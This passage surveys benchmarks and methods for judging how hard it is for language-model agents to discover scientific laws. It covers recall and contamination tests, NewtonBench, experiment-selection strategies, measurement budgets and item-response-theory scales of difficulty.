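The difficulty of finding a law also depends on the solver's prior knowledge. PySR missed Planck's law in all five of Cranmer's trials, but a physics student might be able to write it down from memory. Language models are trained on far more physics text than any student reads, so a test built on textbook laws may measure recall instead of the ability to discover laws.

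### The cost of a law under a prior

A law has a description length of roughly −ln *p* nats, where *p* is the prior probability that the solver assigns to the law's structure. A solver that draws formulas at random from its prior needs 1/*p* draws on average to find the right one, so each extra nat multiplies the expected number of draws by about 2.7.

Two possible laws for the brightness of a glowing object at frequency ν and temperature *T* are Planck's law, *a*ν³/(exp(*b*ν/*T*) − 1), and an invented law, *aT* sin ν, where *a* and *b* are open constants. A random solver writes formulas one symbol at a time, picking each from a list of twelve: +, −, ×, ÷, power, exp, sin, ν, *T*, 1, 3 and an open constant, so it gives a formula whose tree has *n* nodes a probability of 12⁻ⁿ. A language model can use the meanings of the variables. It might, for example, propose Planck's law in 90% of attempts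 and the invented law in one attempt in ten billion.

| Law | Nodes | Cost to the random solver | Cost to the language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planck's law | 14 | 34.8 nats | 0.1 nats |
| *aT* sin ν | 6 | 14.9 nats | 23.0 nats |

The random solver needs about three million draws to find the invented law and over a quadrillion to find Planck's. For the language model, Planck's law is much easier, even though its formula is longer. Real solvers learn from near misses, so these numbers are only a rough guide to how long a search takes.

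A strong prior can also delay discovery. Suppose the true law is a slightly altered version of Planck's, and the model assigns it a prior probability of one in ten billion. The textbook version then starts with a lead of 22.9 nats in log probability. If the mean squared difference between the two laws' predictions is a tenth of the noise variance, each reading reduces that lead by about ½ ln 1.1 = 0.048 nats. The altered law becomes more probable than the textbook one only after about 480 readings.

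### Measuring what a model already knows

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, tested language models' prior knowledge. They gave each model the names, units, descriptions and typical ranges of a problem's variables, but no data, and asked for the standard formula. A model counted as recalling a law if at least three of its five answers had the right structure.

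Ten OpenAI models recalled an average of 58.8% of the AI Feynman formulas and 28.3% of 118 formulas from research papers. GPT-6 recalled 76.0% of the Feynman formulas and 33.9% of the research formulas. Benchmarks made of Feynman formulas, such as SRSD, are therefore a poor test of discovery for current language models.

Five answers are enough to identify well-known laws but not to rank the others. If a model gets all five wrong, its true probability of answering correctly on any one attempt could be as high as 45% or as low as one in ten billion.

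### Rewritten and synthetic equations

*LLM-SRBench* (Shojaee, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) contains problems designed to prevent a model from solving them by recall. One part, LSR-Transform, has 111 Feynman formulas rearranged so that an input and the output trade places. Newton's law of gravitation, for example, could become a formula for distance, *r* = √(*Gm*₁*m*₂/*F*). The new formulas fall within the originals' range of lengths, and the benchmark excludes any that a language model could write down without data. The other part, LSR-Synth, has 128 problems that combine familiar terms with invented ones. A reaction rate might include both the standard −*kA*² and the invented *kA*²/(1 + *βA*⁴), where *A* is a concentration. In both parts, the solver gets data and a description of the variables.

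The table gives symbolic recovery rates for some of the solvers tested. LLM-SR has a language model write formulas as short programs and improves them by evolutionary search. LaSR extends PySR with a language model that looks for ideas shared by successful formulas.

| Solver | LSR-Transform | Chemistry | Biology | Physics | Materials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini without data | 7.2% | 0% | 0% | 4.5% | 0% |
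| LLM-SR, GPT-4o-mini | 31.5% | 11.1% | 16.7% | 9.9% | 20.2% |
| LLM-SR, Llama-3.1-8B | 30.6% | 8.3% | 25.3% | 7.0% | 4.1% |
| LLM-SR, GPT-3.5-turbo | 10.8% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 12.4% |
| LaSR, GPT-4o-mini | 6.3% | 2.8% | 8.3% | 9.9% | 28.1% |

When the benchmark was released, the best result on LSR-Transform was 31.5%. Shojaee and colleagues give 28.1% as the best result on LSR-Synth, but this figure covers only materials science. Across all LSR-Synth fields, LLM-SR with GPT-4o-mini had an average of about 14%, weighted by the number of problems in each field.

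Solvers recovered fewer rearranged laws than original Feynman laws of the same size, even among formulas with at most 15 nodes. Rearranging a law doesn't change its physics or its variables, so the gap suggests that familiarity helps. But the gap probably overstates this effect, because the designers had removed the rearranged problems that a model could solve without data, and because rearranging can introduce roots and quotients that make a formula harder to find regardless of familiarity.

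The invented terms in LSR-Synth may not be very novel to a language model either. GPT-4o generated them and evaluated their novelty, and two human experts then checked that they were plausible. Other language models may well generate similar terms.

### Removing the descriptions

By October 2026, the best reported recovery rate on LSR-Transform had risen to 93.69%. According to 机器之心, Tsinghua University's SRHarness system reached this rate with DeepSeek-v4-flash as its language model. SRHarness gives the model standard tools for analysing data and fitting formulas, keeps a lasting record of candidate formulas and the evidence for them, and manages long searches. Its developers also used LSR-Transform-Anon, an anonymised version of the benchmark that omits the scientific background and the meanings of the variables.

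| Solver | Language model | With descriptions | Anonymised |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-SR (2025) | GPT-4o-mini | 31.53% | not reported |
| SR-Scientist | DeepSeek-v4-flash | 62.16% | 39.64% |
| SRHarness | DeepSeek-v4-flash | 93.69% | 72.97% |
| Codex | DeepSeek-v4-flash | not reported | 20.72% |
| Codex | GPT-5.5 | not reported | 68.47% |

SRHarness can't account for the whole rise from 31.53% to 93.69%, because SR-Scientist had already reached 62.16% with the same DeepSeek model. The problems had also been public for well over a year, so newer models may have seen them in training.

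Both systems recovered about two dozen fewer laws when the problems were anonymised. SRHarness fell from 104 of the 111 laws to 81, and SR-Scientist from 69 to 44. Even without descriptions, SRHarness recovered more than twice as many laws as the best 2025 solver had with them, so recall prompted by variable names can't explain all of the progress since 2025. A model could still recognise a familiar law from the pattern in the numbers, which anonymising doesn't hide.

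Codex's low score with the DeepSeek model is harder to interpret, because there is no result for the same pairing on problems with descriptions. The score could reflect missing context or a general weakness at this kind of task. Better tools and a stronger language model both helped. SRHarness recovered 58 more anonymised laws than Codex did with the same model, and GPT-5.5 raised Codex's own total by 53. In a separate comparison on anonymised problems, SRHarness's recovery rate fell from 79.28% to 67.57% when the model had only a tool for running code.

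SRHarness's reported scores on LSR-Synth, from 78% in one field to 96% in another, measure numerical prediction outside the range of the training data, so they aren't comparable with the symbolic rates from 2025. *AutoSR* (2026) reports that its system recovered the symbolic form of all six laws selected from LSR-Transform, in 6 to 16 minutes each. Shojaee and colleagues didn't publish the earlier solvers' answers to individual problems, so it is unclear how hard those six were.

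Removing the descriptions prevents a solver from reciting a law it already knows, and also from deriving one from the units. A solver that knows the output is a time and the inputs are a length and an acceleration can work out from the units alone that the law is *c*√(*l*/*g*), even if it has never come across a pendulum. Given two unnamed columns, it has to find the square root and the quotient by search. The 23 laws that SRHarness lost could include some it had recited and some it had derived from units, and the scores don't separate the two.

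*PhysGym* (2025) varies how much background knowledge an agent gets about a simulated physics problem and lets it run experiments. Background knowledge mattered most on harder tasks, and agents with less of it ran more experiments. A difficulty scale therefore can't just add a fixed penalty for missing background, since the penalty would be too large for easy laws or too small for hard ones.

### Real and parallel versions of a problem

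Huang and colleagues kept the descriptions and changed the law instead. Their benchmark, SciLaws-Bench, has 118 problems from current research in six disciplines. Each problem has two versions. In the Real version, the agent gets existing scientific data and tries to beat the best published formula. Matching that formula scores 50%, and perfect prediction scores 100%.

In the Parallel version, a simulator generates data from a new variant of a published formula, such as a law of earthquake shaking with an extra term for energy lost over distance. The agent starts with no data and chooses what to measure. It scores 50% for finding the published formula and 100% for finding the full variant. The table shows average scores for eight of the fourteen models.

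| Model | Published formulas recalled without data | Real | Parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 33.9% | 51.3% | 72.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 44.1% | 48.9% | 58.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 34.7% | 50.1% | 58.3% |
| GLM-5.2 | 35.6% | 45.8% | 52.1% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 28.8% | 46.1% | 50.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4 Pro | 31.4% | 44.0% | 49.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 28.8% | 47.4% | 47.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 15.3% | 20.6% | 33.5% |

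Recall seems to have helped agents find the published part of a law but not the new part. All fourteen models could recall the published formula for 11 problems, and none could for 46. In the Parallel version, agents recovered at least the published form in 92% of attempts on the familiar problems and 61% on the unfamiliar ones. They recovered the full law in 12–13% of attempts on both groups. On the Beer–Lambert law, which describes how a material absorbs light, every model found the published form, but none found the full altered law.

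These rates imply that agents who had the published form went on to find the full law about 14% of the time on familiar problems and 20% on unfamiliar ones. This may be because agents stop looking sooner when they recognise a formula. But there were only 11 familiar problems, and their new terms may have happened to be harder to detect.

In the Real version, agents clearly beat the published formula in 12% of attempts on the familiar problems and 36% on the unfamiliar ones. Some formulas may be famous because they are hard to improve, so this difference doesn't mean that not knowing the law helps.

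GPT-6 recalled fewer published formulas than Claude Opus 5.5, yet it scored 14 points higher in the Parallel version. It recovered the full law in 42% of all problems and in 39% of the problems whose published formula no model could recall. Memory of the published formulas therefore probably explains little of GPT-6's lead.

### Contamination or competence?

Researchers disagree about whether a system's familiarity with a law spoils a test of its ability to discover that law. *Deliberate Evolution* (2026) warns that strong scores on older benchmarks such as SRBench and SRSD may partly reflect memorisation, and uses LLM-SRBench for that reason.

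On the other view, background knowledge is part of what makes a scientist good. *LLM-Based Scientific Equation Discovery via Physics-Informed Token-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats a language model's scientific knowledge as an asset and adds to it. The method keeps training the model during the search and penalises formulas that add quantities with mismatched units. For turbulence, it also penalises formulas that break known rules, such as how stresses fade near a wall. It applies these penalties only once a formula fits the data fairly well, because strict rules early on could eliminate promising candidates.

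Distinguishing knowledge of the answer from knowledge of the field resolves much of the dispute. Scientists working on an open problem know the units, the usual terms and the laws of similar systems, but not the answer. A test is easier than their problem if its answer is in the training data, and usually harder if it has no variable names.

Planck's work in 1900 shows how much knowledge of a field can make a law easier to discover. He already had Wien's law, *a*ν³/exp(*b*ν/*T*), which differs from his own only by the −1 in the denominator. For the random solver, building Planck's law from nothing has a difficulty of 34.8 nats. Starting from Wien's law, the solver only has to choose a node to change, an operator and a number, with twelve options for each. That gives 12 × 12 × 12 = 1,728 possible choices, a difficulty of about 7.5 nats.

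If familiarity with a law counts as contamination, a scale should use a fixed prior, such as a count of symbols, and its builders should test it on anonymised or altered laws. Such a scale would be stable and easy to compute, but it would overrate the difficulty of laws that are a small step from known ones. If background knowledge is a legitimate part of skill, the scale should measure a law's difficulty relative to what the field already knows, and the tests should keep the descriptions. This is closer to real research, but someone has to specify what the field knows, and the answer must not be in the training data. Forecasts of research need this second kind of scale, along with a no-data test like that of Huang and colleagues to catch laws that the solver can recite. The Parallel problems come close to meeting this need, because each hidden law is a plausible extension of a published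 one.

### Why a scale that ignores the prior will drift

Suppose researchers calibrate a scale in 2025, when models give one of its laws a prior probability of one in ten billion. The next generation of models trains on the published benchmark, and the probability rises to one half. The law's negative log probability falls from 23 nats to 0.7, although its formula, noise and data have not changed. Researchers using a scale that ignores the prior would attribute the higher success rate to greater skill and predict similar gains on new laws of the same size.

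Recall changes by different amounts from model to model, so a uniform correction wouldn't solve the problem. In the tests by Huang and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 recalled 44.1% of the research formulas, up from 33.9% for Claude Opus 4.8, while GPT-6 recalled slightly fewer than GPT-5.5.

A solver's effective prior can also change when its language model stays the same. In *Learning to Design SR Solvers*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) optimised only the instructions, examples and workflow around fixed language models. These affect which formulas the models propose and how the models respond to errors. Averaged over three models, their system predicted the data to within 1% on 61.33% of LSR-Synth problems, compared with about 42% for the next best system.

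A scale should therefore record the information each task gives the solver, and its users should repeat the no-data test whenever the language model or the tools around it change. A task no longer measures discovery for a solver that can produce its law without data. Users should also keep adding newly written laws. If a solver does much better on old tasks than on new ones with the same rating, it has probably learned something about the old tasks that the no-data test missed.

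## Laws embedded in larger systems, and the choice of experiments

Scientists can rarely read a law's output directly from an instrument. Astronomers, for example, calculate the Sun's pull on a planet from the planet's motion. NewtonBench tests how much harder indirect measurement makes discovery by giving agents the same law on its own and inside two larger systems.

### One law in three settings

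One of the altered laws of gravity that Zheng and colleagues wrote for the benchmark is *F* = *G*′*m*₁*m*₂/*r*^1.5. In the easiest setting, the agent chooses both masses and the distance, and the simulator returns the force. Doubling the distance divides the force by 2.83, which is 2^1.5, so the agent can find the exponent from two readings.

In the simple system, the agent observes motion along a line instead of the force. Suppose the first body stays fixed and the second falls towards it from rest at distance *r*₀. The agent knows that force equals mass times acceleration, but the distance changes throughout the fall, and the force changes with it. If *k* = *G*′*m*₁, the speed *v* at distance *r* follows

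*v*² = 4*k*(1/√*r* − 1/√*r*₀).

The exponent 1.5 no longer appears in the relation between the measured quantities. The agent has to estimate accelerations from successive speeds, or guess a force law and work out the motion it would cause.

In the complex system, the bodies orbit. A circular orbit would have a period of 2π*r*^1.25/√*k*, so doubling the distance would multiply the period by 2.38, compared with 2.83 under Newton's law. Most starting velocities give non-circular orbits, which have no such simple formula. For these, the agent has to work in two dimensions and will usually need to simulate each candidate law.

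The agent receives every equation in the system except the law itself, so the extra equations make the law harder to see but don't hide it. In the simple system for the speed of sound, a pulse bounces off a wall at distance *d* and the simulator returns only the echo time, *t* = 2*d*/*v*. Since the agent sets *d*, it can calculate *v* = 2*d*/*t*. Zheng and colleagues prove that a finite number of noiseless experiments is enough for every task, assuming that the agent can undo the known equations and that some finite set of readings separates all the candidate laws. The second assumption nearly restates the conclusion, and the proof doesn't show that the benchmark's limit on readings is high enough. Still, the known equations add no unknowns, so when an agent finds a law in isolation but misses it in a larger system, the likely cause is a search failure.

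### NewtonBench's grid of difficulty

The benchmark starts from 12 known laws. Experts changed operators or exponents in each law to make three easy, three medium and three hard versions, graded by the number of changes. These 108 laws, each in three settings, make 324 tasks. An agent gets ten rounds of experiments with up to 20 readings each.

In October 2025, GPT-5 was the best of the 11 models that Zheng and colleagues tested. *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* has results from November 2026 for three newer models, none among the strongest of that year. Each cell gives the recovery rates for easy, medium and hard laws, in percent.

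| Setting | GPT-5 | Muse Glimmer 30B | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Gemini 3.7 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law alone | 92.4 / 91.7 / 83.3 | 94.4 / 90.3 / 56.9 | 86.1 / 74.1 / 44.4 | 78.7 / 67.6 / 25.0 |
| Simple system | 94.4 / 83.3 / 65.3 | 94.4 / 81.9 / 38.9 | 74.1 / 55.6 / 22.2 | 56.5 / 34.3 / 7.4 |
| Complex system | 68.8 / 47.2 / 29.9 | 76.4 / 52.8 / 12.5 | 38.0 / 21.3 / 3.7 | 41.7 / 20.4 / 7.4 |
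| Average | 72.9 | 66.5 | 46.6 | 37.7 |

The simple system did not lower GPT-5's score on easy laws but lowered it by 18 points on hard ones. The complex system lowered it by 24 points on easy laws and 53 on hard ones. Percentage-point differences are compressed near 100%, so the next section compares these drops in log-odds.

Within each setting, all four models did worse as the laws got harder. Moving laws of the same level into a larger system never raised the recovery rate, except for GPT-5's two-point gain on easy laws in simple systems, which is within the variation between runs. But no single difficulty ranking of the nine combinations of law level and setting fits all four models. GPT-5 and Flash-Lite did better on hard laws alone than on easy laws in complex systems, while Muse Glimmer and Gemini 3.7 Flash did the opposite. Muse Glimmer also did better than GPT-5 on easy and medium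 laws in complex systems, but much worse on hard laws in every setting. Handling a complicated equation and a complicated apparatus therefore seem to be partly separate skills, and a single ability score per model would not distinguish them.

The newer models' scores also depend on how they organise their work. Average scores rose to 72.1% for Muse Glimmer, 60.9% for Flash-Lite and 53.0% for Gemini 3.7 Flash when the researchers had the models record their hypotheses and the evidence for and against each one.

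### What the levels leave out

Average accuracy ranged from 18% to 54% between areas of physics, and part of this spread comes from the surrounding systems. Agents recovered laws of heat conduction and laws of sound at similar rates when each law was presented alone (58% and 60%), but in the complex systems they recovered 2% of the heat laws and 45% of the sound laws. The designers built a separate complex system for each area, and these are evidently not equally complex. The number of equations between the law and the measurement would be more informative than the label "complex", and so would whether the agent can set the law's inputs directly.

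The equation levels also mix complexity with unfamiliarity, but individual laws show that the two can come apart:

| Level | Law | Nodes in the expression tree |
|---|---|---|
| Newton's law | *Gm*₁*m*₂/*r*² | 9 |
| Easy | *G*′*m*₁*m*₂/*r*^1.5 | 9 |
| Medium | *G*′(*m*₁*m*₂)²/*r*^1.5 | 11 |
| Hard | *G*′(*m*₁ + *m*₂)²/*r*^1.5 | 11 |

The easy law is less familiar than Newton's but no larger, and the hard law is the same size as the medium one. The step from medium to hard also changes the form of the law. The first three laws are pure power laws, which become straight lines when the agent takes logarithms, but the hard law is not. Comparing laws of the same size could separate the effects of these differences, which averages by level cannot do.

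### Why a code tool hurt the stronger models

Zheng and colleagues ran every model again with a tool for executing Python. The five models that had scored below 40% gained 2 to 11 points, while the six that had scored 40% or more lost 3 to 11. For example, GPT-4.1 rose from 5.3% to 16.1%, and GPT-5 fell from 72.9% to 69.6%.

The weaker models seem to have needed code for arithmetic, which made up 45% of GPT-4.1's code use, compared with 17% of GPT-5-mini's. GPT-5-mini used code mostly to fit functions (69%), which may have encouraged it to refine an early guess.

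Two runs by Gemini 2.5 Flash show how this can happen. The hidden law was *Q* = *mc*^2.5 Δ*T*, an altered law of heat transfer, and the model could measure only the power given off. Without the tool, it worked out that doubling *c* multiplied the heat by about 5.7, took the base-2 logarithm to get 2.5, and found the law. With the tool, it wrote programs to test *c*², Δ*T*² and other whole-number powers, none of which fitted. It then ran out of turns and submitted the textbook law, *Q* = *mc*Δ*T*, which its data had contradicted.

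With the tool, GPT-5 scored 3 points lower on laws alone and 7 points lower in simple systems, but its average in complex systems stayed at 48.6%. If calculation had been the main obstacle in complex systems, the tool should have helped most there.

### Choosing data that separate rival laws

The shortened table in the first section fits both 36/*d*² and 85 − 60*d* + 11*d*². A solver that can take new measurements should pick a distance at which the two formulas disagree. At *d* = 3.1 they predict 3.75 and 4.71, and at *d* = 4 they predict 2.25 and 21. If the noise is the same at both distances, one reading at 4 is worth about 380 readings at 3.1, because the number of readings needed to tell the formulas apart is inversely proportional to the square of the difference between their predictions.

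*Model Discovery Agent* extends this to many rivals. The program assigns each candidate law a probability and looks for the experiment χ with the largest

*I*(*M*; *Y*χ | *D*),

the mutual information between the identity of the true law, *M*, and the experiment's outcome, *Y*χ, given the data so far, *D*. This is the average amount by which the outcome would reduce uncertainty about which law is true. With two equally likely laws, it is ln 2, or 0.69 nats, where their predictions differ by far more than the noise, and zero where they coincide. The exact value is hard to compute, so the program approximates it by how much the candidates' predictions disagree.

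Language models sometimes design such tests unprompted. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated room in which a red and a blue ball changed colour when they collided and changed back at the next collision. The balls might have been exchanging colours, or each might have been flipping independently. GPT-6 Astra collided two red balls, which would both stay red if they exchanged colours and both turn blue if they flipped. Both stayed red, which ruled out flipping.

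This strategy works only if the true law, or something close to it, is among the candidates. *LLM-AutoSciLab* compares its own system with a standard Bayesian method for choosing experiments on enzyme reactions. The Bayesian method recovered 78% of the easy laws, compared with 56% for LLM-AutoSciLab. It recovered none of the hard laws, probably because they were not among its candidates, while LLM-AutoSciLab recovered 43% of them.

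### How much the selection rule matters

LLM-AutoSciLab uses a small language model to propose many candidate laws and a larger one to pick a leading hypothesis and some alternatives. It then takes measurements where these hypotheses disagree most. Once one hypothesis looks stable, it switches to measurements that help estimate the coefficients, and PySR does much of the fitting. On NewtonBench, it could take up to 20 readings and measured each law's output directly, with no surrounding system.

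| Solver | Easy | Medium | Hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-AutoSciLab, with GPT-4o-mini | 79.2% | 72.2% | 51.4% | 67.6% |
| Bayesian optimisation | 40.3% | 27.8% | 5.6% | 24.5% |
| PySR on a fixed dataset | 38.9% | 27.8% | 5.6% | 24.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 16.7% | 2.8% | 0% | 6.5% |

PySR's formulas predicted almost perfectly on 75% of the tasks, so PySR often found a wrong formula that fit the data. Removing LLM-AutoSciLab's rule for choosing experiments substantially reduced recovery on all three benchmarks.

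Their estimates of how many readings the rule saves are less reliable. They report that the strongest competing methods that choose their own data need 2.6 to 3.1 times as many readings to match LLM-AutoSciLab on NewtonBench. But in their plot of recovery against budget, the second-best method falls short even with five times as many.

A second experiment suggests that the selection rule may matter little on these tasks. In *Explore, Then Commit*, Mandve and Fernando (2026) ran 576 trials on NewtonBench laws without noise or a surrounding system. In two of their eight configurations, the model experimented freely, with or without a code tool. In the other six, a program first varied one input at a time and fitted a power law to the results. The model then proposed up to five laws, and the program chose further readings, at most four per batch, either at random or by one of two measures of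 disagreement between the proposed laws. The model then wrote its answer in a fresh session that contained the data and any draft law, but not the earlier discussion.

The table covers medium laws with a code tool. Each row summarises 24 trials, and the error is on a logarithmic scale.

| Model | How it chose readings | Average readings | Laws recovered | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | Freely | 22.5 | 4 | 2.514 |
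| | Disagreement (variance) | 8.3 | 10 | 0.189 |
| | Disagreement (pairwise) | 8.3 | 10 | 0.155 |
| | At random | 9.0 | 9 | 0.263 |
| GPT-4.1 | Freely | 43.0 | 9 | 0.626 |
| | Disagreement (variance) | 9.2 | 10 | 0.115 |
| | Disagreement (pairwise) | 8.3 | 10 | 0.118 |
| | At random | 9.2 | 11 | 0.213 |

The structured procedure used far fewer readings and predicted much better. But choosing experiments at random recovered about as many laws as either disagreement rule, so the gain in recovery must come mostly from other parts of the procedure. The automatic power-law fit may be one of these, since it can reveal the exponents of a law like the medium one for gravity almost immediately. Mandve and Fernando caution that the batch limit applied only to the structured procedure, which may account for some of the reduction in readings.

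Choosing experiments at random probably works well because the data are noiseless. Two different smooth formulas rarely agree exactly at a randomly chosen point, so nearly any new reading can tell them apart. With noise, a reading helps only where the formulas differ by enough to detect, so the choice of experiment should matter more. Neither study tested this: Mandve and Fernando used only noiseless tasks, and LLM-AutoSciLab's comparison without its selection rule did not test the effect of noise.

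Agents can also misread good data. *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery* analyzed 243 NewtonBench runs by Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and found that in 25% of them the agent made claims that its own measurements did not support. In 17%, the agent searched too narrowly.

### What a measurement budget does

Running very few experiments causes data failures. In one of *Model Discovery Agent*'s enzyme tasks, the experimenter controls seven inputs, but only four affect the reaction. After 15 experiments, the program had found the right formula but multiplied it by three spurious factors, one for each irrelevant input, because 15 readings spread over seven inputs are too few to rule out weak effects. Its predictions were still accurate enough to pass. LLM-AutoSciLab, with the same number of experiments, returned a product of powers that failed badly.

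Wiemann and colleagues built the 22 worlds of DiscoverPhysics around features such as forces that fade exponentially with distance, invisible particles and an extra dimension. In the main test, an agent could use up to 16 rounds, and the recorded positions had 5% noise. An agent passed a world if its law predicted new tracks with a squared error below 10% of their variance and its explanation scored at least 0.9 out of 1. On a single attempt, Claude Opus 4.7 passed 26% of the worlds and GPT-5.5 passed 22%. Four of the 11 models did not pass any world, even with five attempts.

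Wiemann and colleagues also tested the two leading models with limits of 2, 4, 8 and 16 rounds. Claude Opus 4.7 improved with each increase in the limit. GPT-5.5 explained the worlds better than Claude with up to 8 rounds, but its explanations and pass rate barely improved after 4. Its predictions kept getting more accurate, so it seems to have settled on a law early and spent the remaining rounds refining the coefficients.

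To measure the value of choosing experiments, DiscoverPhysics replaced the agents' choices with random starting positions. Both leading models did worse, while the open-source models did about equally well either way. These results contrast with those for random choices in *Explore, Then Commit*, perhaps because DiscoverPhysics has noise and its agents must discover which features matter.

In one world, the force between two particles reverses direction back and forth with a period of four time units. Claude Opus 4.7 found the law in one run after noticing that velocities oscillated and requesting longer recordings. In another run, it guessed a constant 1/*r* force from the early motion and then examined shorter and shorter times. The force weakens by only about 5% during the first 0.2 units, so these recordings could hardly show that the guess was wrong. The agent submitted its wrong law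 after using only 5 of its 16 rounds, so a larger budget would not have helped.

In an analysis of 50 failed runs by the two models, GPT-5.5 mostly failed to consider the right kind of law, while Claude's failures were more varied and included poor experiments and poor checking of its own work. Claude Opus 4.7 classified the failures, so the categories are only a rough guide. GPT-5.5's main weakness matches the pattern in Unsatz, where agents with ample budgets for priced experiments usually collected good enough data but still missed the structure.

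The useful quantity for a difficulty scale is therefore the budget divided by the number of readings a competent experimenter would need. If this ratio is below one, the task is impossible for most solvers. Increasing the budget once the ratio is well above one should make little difference to the task's difficulty, even if some agents use the extra readings better than others.

### When nobody says what to look for

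In all these benchmarks, the agent is told that there is a law to find. Yang and colleagues omitted this information. They put 12 language models in 15 simulated scenes of balls and boxes, 14 of which had one altered law, and invited them to explore freely for up to 100 turns. To count as a discovery, a model's report had to identify the altered law and the conditions under which it applied, and the model's experiments had to support everything in the report.

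GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 16.7% of runs and the other 11 models in none. Most of its reports were well supported but incomplete. In one scene, for example, it established that the red balls it had tested attracted each other but not how the attraction depended on distance. Claude Opus 5, by contrast, identified the altered law in 16.7% of runs, but none of its reports had adequate experimental support.

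GPT-6 Astra's success rate was 16.7%. It was 28.6% when the model was told that the laws might differ and given a clue about each scene, and 4.8% when the model could not build instruments. With about 42 runs per condition, either difference could be due to chance. Raising the limit from 100 turns to 500 did not help, because the model stopped after about 40 turns either way, sometimes before answering questions it had raised itself.

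## Combining the properties into one scale

The properties covered so far have different units, such as nats for formula size, a ratio for noise and a count for hidden variables. A single scale needs a common unit. Educational testers have used one for decades through *item response theory*, the family of statistical models behind many standardised tests. These models put a person's ability and a question's difficulty on the same scale.

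### Ability minus difficulty

The simplest of these models is the Rasch model, which the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published in 1960. If a solver has a probability *p* of success, its odds are *p*/(1 − *p*), and the model is

ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)] = θ − β,

where θ is the solver's ability and β is the task's difficulty. The left-hand side is the *log-odds* of success.

| Ability minus difficulty | −4 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
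|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 2% | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% | 98% |

On a log-odds scale, one extra unit of difficulty lowers a 50% chance of success to 27%, but a 98% chance only to 95%. Percentage points therefore understate changes near the top and bottom. GPT-5 lost 24 percentage points on NewtonBench's easy laws and 53 on its hard laws when they were moved into complex systems. In log-odds, those drops are 1.71 and 2.46, so much of the difference between them came from the ceiling at 100%.

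The Rasch model relies on the strong assumption that the difference in difficulty between two tasks is the same for every solver. It also estimates each difficulty from recorded successes and failures, so it can't rate a task that no solver has tried.

### Difficulty as a weighted sum

The psychologist Gerhard Fischer removed the second limit in 1973 with the *linear logistic test model*, which calculates difficulty from a task's properties. Baghaei and Hohensinn (2017), in *A Method of Q-Matrix Validation for the Linear Logistic Test Model*, give it as

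β*ᵢ* = Σ*ⱼ* *qᵢⱼ*η*ⱼ* + *c*,

where *qᵢⱼ* is the amount of property *j* in task *i*, η*ⱼ* is the weight of that property, and *c* is a constant that sets the zero point.

Suppose two tasks have the same law and the same data, except that the second has an extra irrelevant column. If a solver succeeds in 88% of attempts at the first task and 73% at the second, its log-odds of success fall from about 2 to about 1, so the column has a weight of about 1. In practice, a computer estimates all the weights together by finding the solver abilities and property weights that make the recorded successes and failures most probable. This is logistic regression with one term for each solver and one for each property.

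This works only if the properties vary separately. NewtonBench's equation levels, for example, can yield only one weight for complexity and unfamiliarity together.

For law discovery, the evidence favours recording these quantities:

| Property | Quantity |
|---|---|
| Size and unfamiliarity of the law | Nats needed to state its structure, given a fixed list of operators and the background supplied |
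| Noise | Noise as a fraction of the law's threshold, plus whether there is any noise |
| Derivatives | Number of times the solver must differentiate its measurements |
| Informativeness of the data | Average squared difference between the law and its closest rival of similar size |
| Hidden variables | Number |
| Irrelevant columns | Number, with copies of real variables counted separately |
| Surrounding system | Number of equations between the law and the measurements |
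| Budget | Measurements allowed, divided by measurements a competent experimenter needs |

Some of these properties can't go into a weighted sum, because a sum lets an easy property offset a hard one. Even a very short formula can't make up for data that fit two laws equally well. A scale should therefore set aside tasks where the closest rival law fits the data exactly, the budget is too small, or the solver can state the law without data, and apply the weighted sum to the rest.

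### How well weighted sums predict difficulty for people

The standard check compares the weighted sum with a Rasch model in which every question has its own freely estimated difficulty. This check almost always rejects the weighted sum, because the weighted sum has to account for every difference in difficulty exactly. *Exploring the Influence of Item Characteristics in a Spatial Reasoning Task* reports such a rejection even though the weighted sum accounted for 88% of the variance in difficulty. *Mental Rotation Performance* reports another, where the weighted sum accounted for 81%.

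Researchers therefore rely mostly on the correlation between the freely estimated difficulties and those calculated from properties. Baghaei and Hohensinn showed how easily this correlation can mislead. When they replaced the table of properties with random zeros and ones for two English-language tests, they still got average correlations of 0.50 to 0.55. The genuine table for the reading test gave a correlation of 0.72, but more than 5% of the random tables gave a higher one.

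Random properties do this well when there are many weights and few questions. On average, *m* random properties account for *m*/(*n* − 1) of the variance among *n* questions. The reading test has five properties and 17 questions, so random properties would account for 5/16 of the variance, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.56. Eight random properties would reach a correlation of about 0.85 on 12 laws but only 0.13 on 500, so a scale for law discovery needs hundreds of laws.

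The closest human equivalent of law discovery is the number-series test, in which people find a hidden rule and continue the sequence. *Evaluating an Automated Number Series Item Generator Using Linear Logistic Test Models* (Loe, Sun and colleagues, 2018) reports results from 570 people tested on sequences built from five features. A changing step between numbers, as in 1, 2, 4, 7, 11, added most to difficulty, while interleaving two separate sequences added least. Together, the five features accounted for 69% of the variance in difficulty.

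That figure is less impressive than it looks because the 49 sequences analysed came from only 11 templates, and sequences from the same template have the same features. Five random features would account for roughly half of the variance between 11 templates. Loe and colleagues also tested the weights on the same sequences they had used to fit them.

Sequences from the same template sometimes differed widely in difficulty, so Loe and colleagues added a random error for each sequence: β*ᵢ* = Σ*ⱼ* *qᵢⱼ*η*ⱼ* + ε*ᵢ*. This version fitted far better. It also gave more realistic margins of error, and one of the five features was no longer statistically significant.

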